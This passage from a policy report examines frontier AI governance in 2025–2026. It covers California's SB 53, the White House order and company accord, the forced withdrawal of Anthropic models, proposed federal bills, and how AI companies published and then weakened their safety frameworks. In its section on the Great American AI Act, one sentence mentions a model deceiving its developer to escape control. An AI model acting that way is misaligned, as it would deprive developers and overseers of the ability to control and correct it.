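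A company covered by SB 53 can now face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, whatever happens at a summit. The law addresses the fear among critics of the Paris summit that companies would ignore their promises once ministers stopped asking about them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks even as the federal government tried to stop states from regulating frontier AI.

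### The White House in 2026

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in late September 2026 JD Vance again favoured working with AI companies over regulating them, as he had in Paris. Between those two occasions, the administration he serves in had forced an American company to withdraw its best models.

The year's main order on frontier AI was, on paper, consistent with Vance's speech. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order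 gave the work to security agencies and the Treasury. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that it did not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience of such tests.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that officials had first tried to persuade the company to delay its latest models. The department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Read literally, the order would also have cut off the British testers at AISI.

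Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questioned whether export law fitted the case. One possible legal basis was a Biden-era control on model weights, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in May 2025.

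Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that government pressure had led it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection to making this arrangement "the long-term default".

Critics on the right and left agree that the system is not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, calls it involuntary licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". The text of the June order does not support that description, but the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI does. A company that has seen the government shut down a rival's product will hesitate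 to decline a voluntary review.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration finished the review framework in August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it in September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare, Conner asked which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is especially important for Britain, because AISI's testing depends on American companies being free to give it access. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish and explain their thresholds, but the US government did not publish or explain its own.

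The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September was gentler. Trump said the companies understood that they "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

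Like the Seoul commitments, this arrangement relies on companies to examine themselves, but it adds an outside check that Seoul left largely to their discretion. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

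Congress has been considering firmer rules. A draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in statute but could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a serious incident is broader than the state laws' in not requiring actual harm, but leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

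By December three stronger bills had been proposed, none of which would override stricter state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill, but its Republican co-author has not put his name to the revised version. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues saw this as formalising what the administration was already doing.

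The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Models would also have to meet government safety standards. That would give the United States official limits of the kind ministers discussed at Seoul, although most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

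## Whether companies kept their part

Most of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published a safety framework, but few of the frameworks would require a company to do anything it didn't want to do. The leading developers loosened some of their promises in 2025 and 2026. The timing of the changes and the reasons the companies gave suggest that competition drove them more than the Paris summit did.

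### Who published a framework

The deadline fell on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its tracker of the sixteen original signatories. One of the tracker's two judgements was whether a company had publicly met every part of the promise. Six companies had done so, four had partly done so and six had fallen short, according to the summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025).

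Midas also gave each policy a letter grade for its quality as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Anthropic's B- was the highest, and six companies got an F. A company could meet every part of the promise and still get a mediocre grade, often because its thresholds were vague. Midas criticised even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague thresholds. The grades are one group's opinion, but anyone can check which companies published something.

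By December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks among the twenty signatories. Four of the twenty had joined only days before the deadline, so it is fairer to count them separately. The names come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something less | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | Ten: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Two: IBM, Samsung | Four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
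| Four that joined later | Two: Magic, Nvidia | None | Two: 01.ai, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices.

The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the other eight companies appears to have published a framework since. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

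Mistral received a failing grade in the institute's July 2026 index. It told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users, it said, can add whatever safety controls they need. But a company cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so its decision before release, which a framework is meant to govern, matters more. When Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026, it had apparently still not kept the promise it made in Seoul.

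Some of the published frameworks omit things the companies promised at Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for holding back a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. These three elements are the core of what the Commitments describe, and at the end of 2025 only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had published all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

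### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than wording such as "may consider".

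Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33% and a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers were comparing a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also calculated that a framework combining the companies' best existing practices, with the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion, would score 54%, three times the median.

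G42 has a formal management committee for AI risk, which most of the other companies lack. Microsoft names the executives responsible for particular risk decisions. Other companies could copy these arrangements without waiting for new research.

Analysing risk is harder, and even the combined score for it was 39%. No company reached 25% for defining the maximum risk it would accept, for instance as a number of deaths. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow oversight and audit practices from older industries, but that good methods for measuring frontier AI risks may not exist yet.

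The study has two limitations. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can score well for a threshold that is far too high.

The scores also don't show how companies behave. A company may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or it may ignore the framework. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

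In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues instead scored companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight promises made to the White House in 2023. Companies averaged 52% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%. The two studies use different scales, so the 52% average does not mean that companies behave better than their frameworks suggest. Both studies found very large differences between companies that had made similar promises.

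### Promises with conditions

Some companies attached conditions to their frameworks from the start. Google DeepMind published a version of its framework days before the Paris summit and described certain safeguards in it as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasoned that some precautions do much less for society if only one company takes them.

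Meta's framework, published the same week, makes protection against theft depend partly on cost. When Meta restricts a dangerous model to a small number of experts, it promises to protect the model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Arguably, these are not commitments, because any company will take precautions that it finds commercially practicable, whether or not it has promised to. Meta also decides what is practicable, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

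The objection is weaker against Google because its condition depends on what its competitors do. Outsiders can observe at least part of that, and governments and other companies can try to change it. But Google does not specify how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much, before it would abandon a safeguard.

Such conditions predate the Seoul commitments. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that METR recommended some flexibility when it introduced safety frameworks in 2023, because a careful company might otherwise slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Under METR's proposal, a company that used this flexibility would have had to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

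Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He argues that a framework can be useful without being binding, because companies will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have publicly linked to safety. His main example is Anthropic's protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. These required work from many parts of the company, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

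The Commitments' promise to stop in extreme cases has no exception for costs or competitors. But the clause that lets companies change their approach, copied in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, covers all eight numbered paragraphs. Read literally, it means a company could drop even its promise to stop and still comply, if it explained why.

### How the companies changed their frameworks

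In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI added a right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An earlier version had included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the newer one.

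xAI replaced its draft of February 2025 with a final version in August. The draft had committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version xAI promised only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

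Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 2.0, the company's written case that a model was safe "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". Under version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Google had previously given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for models that speed up AI research, but now refers only to "historical rates". The new version also lets Google consider how little risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models.

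Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google or xAI. They accept that a company may simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the practice has improved. Google's version 3.0 was also the only framework to cover all four types of risk in the study, including harmful manipulation.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned many of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

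Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

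Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out that its old pledge was never as firm as it looked. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Starting with the second version, in October 2024, a competitor reaching a threshold without equivalent safeguards could be enough. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to prefer an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without being as transparent.

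Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's rewrite at least followed the procedure agreed at Seoul, because the company published its reasons at length. It also keeps a public log of later revisions (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though this did not commit it to pausing. Google made smaller changes but explained them less.

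In July 2026 seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds, a change they called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers relied largely on public material, and Axios noted that several of them have strong concerns about advanced AI. Their conclusion closely matches Anthropic's text. The change is also sharp for Meta, whose framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, still included a promise to "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk.

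### Whether Paris caused the changes

Google and Meta published the conditions in their frameworks before the Paris summit opened, so those conditions cannot be a reaction to what happened there. Anthropic had broadened its exception four months earlier. The companies may have guessed from the summit's name and programme that governments would not press them hard, but that would not explain why Google's condition concerns its competitors.

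OpenAI changed its framework two months after the summit, xAI after six, Google after seven and Anthropic after twelve. If Meta dropped its promise to stop development, it probably did so at least ten months after the summit. These dates do not look like a response to a single event. However, critics of the summit had predicted a gradual decline once governments stopped paying attention, and the dates fit that prediction. The companies' reasons are therefore better evidence of the summit's effect than the timing is.

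Competition is the best-supported explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, also attributed the change to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. This explanation is convenient for the companies because it blames their rivals, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote competitors' behaviour into their frameworks as a reason to do less, and Google did so before the summit.

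The difficulty of measuring risk explains another part of Anthropic's rewrite. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, a situation he calls the "grey zone". A company that paused there would struggle to persuade others that the danger was real.

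Karnofsky also thought the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. An admission could trigger security requirements that the company saw no way to meet in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. These problems would have existed whatever governments did in Paris. They are a good reason to redesign a threshold, but a weaker reason to continue development when a company cannot tell how dangerous its model is.

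New laws could also have encouraged vaguer promises. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so every precise commitment now carries a legal risk. The timing fits Google's revision, which came out the same month the state passed SB 53, but not OpenAI's, which came out five months earlier. Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document in December 2025, so it had less legal reason to weaken its voluntary policy. None of the companies cited legal risk as a reason for its changes.

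Anthropic did cite the political climate when it announced its rewrite, complaining that government action on safety had been slow and that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". That description fits the Paris summit, but Anthropic did not blame the summit and went on to discuss the lack of federal progress in the United States. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week over military uses of its models, though a spokesperson denied any connection with the new policy.

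Karnofsky played down the political explanation. He was sad about the political environment, but he did not think the poor prospects for regulation were recent news, and he said the rewrite was mainly to correct design flaws. He had been pushing for it for about a year, so he began around the time of the summit. But he had also joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job, which explains the timing more simply.

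The summit therefore most plausibly contributed by failing to produce the shared thresholds that ministers had planned. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic argues that the best solution would be for third parties to oversee all frontier developers, with similar standards across countries. Shared thresholds could have been a step towards that, and might have put a company that stopped at less of a disadvantage. But they would have been voluntary, and would have helped only if each company believed its competitors would stop too.
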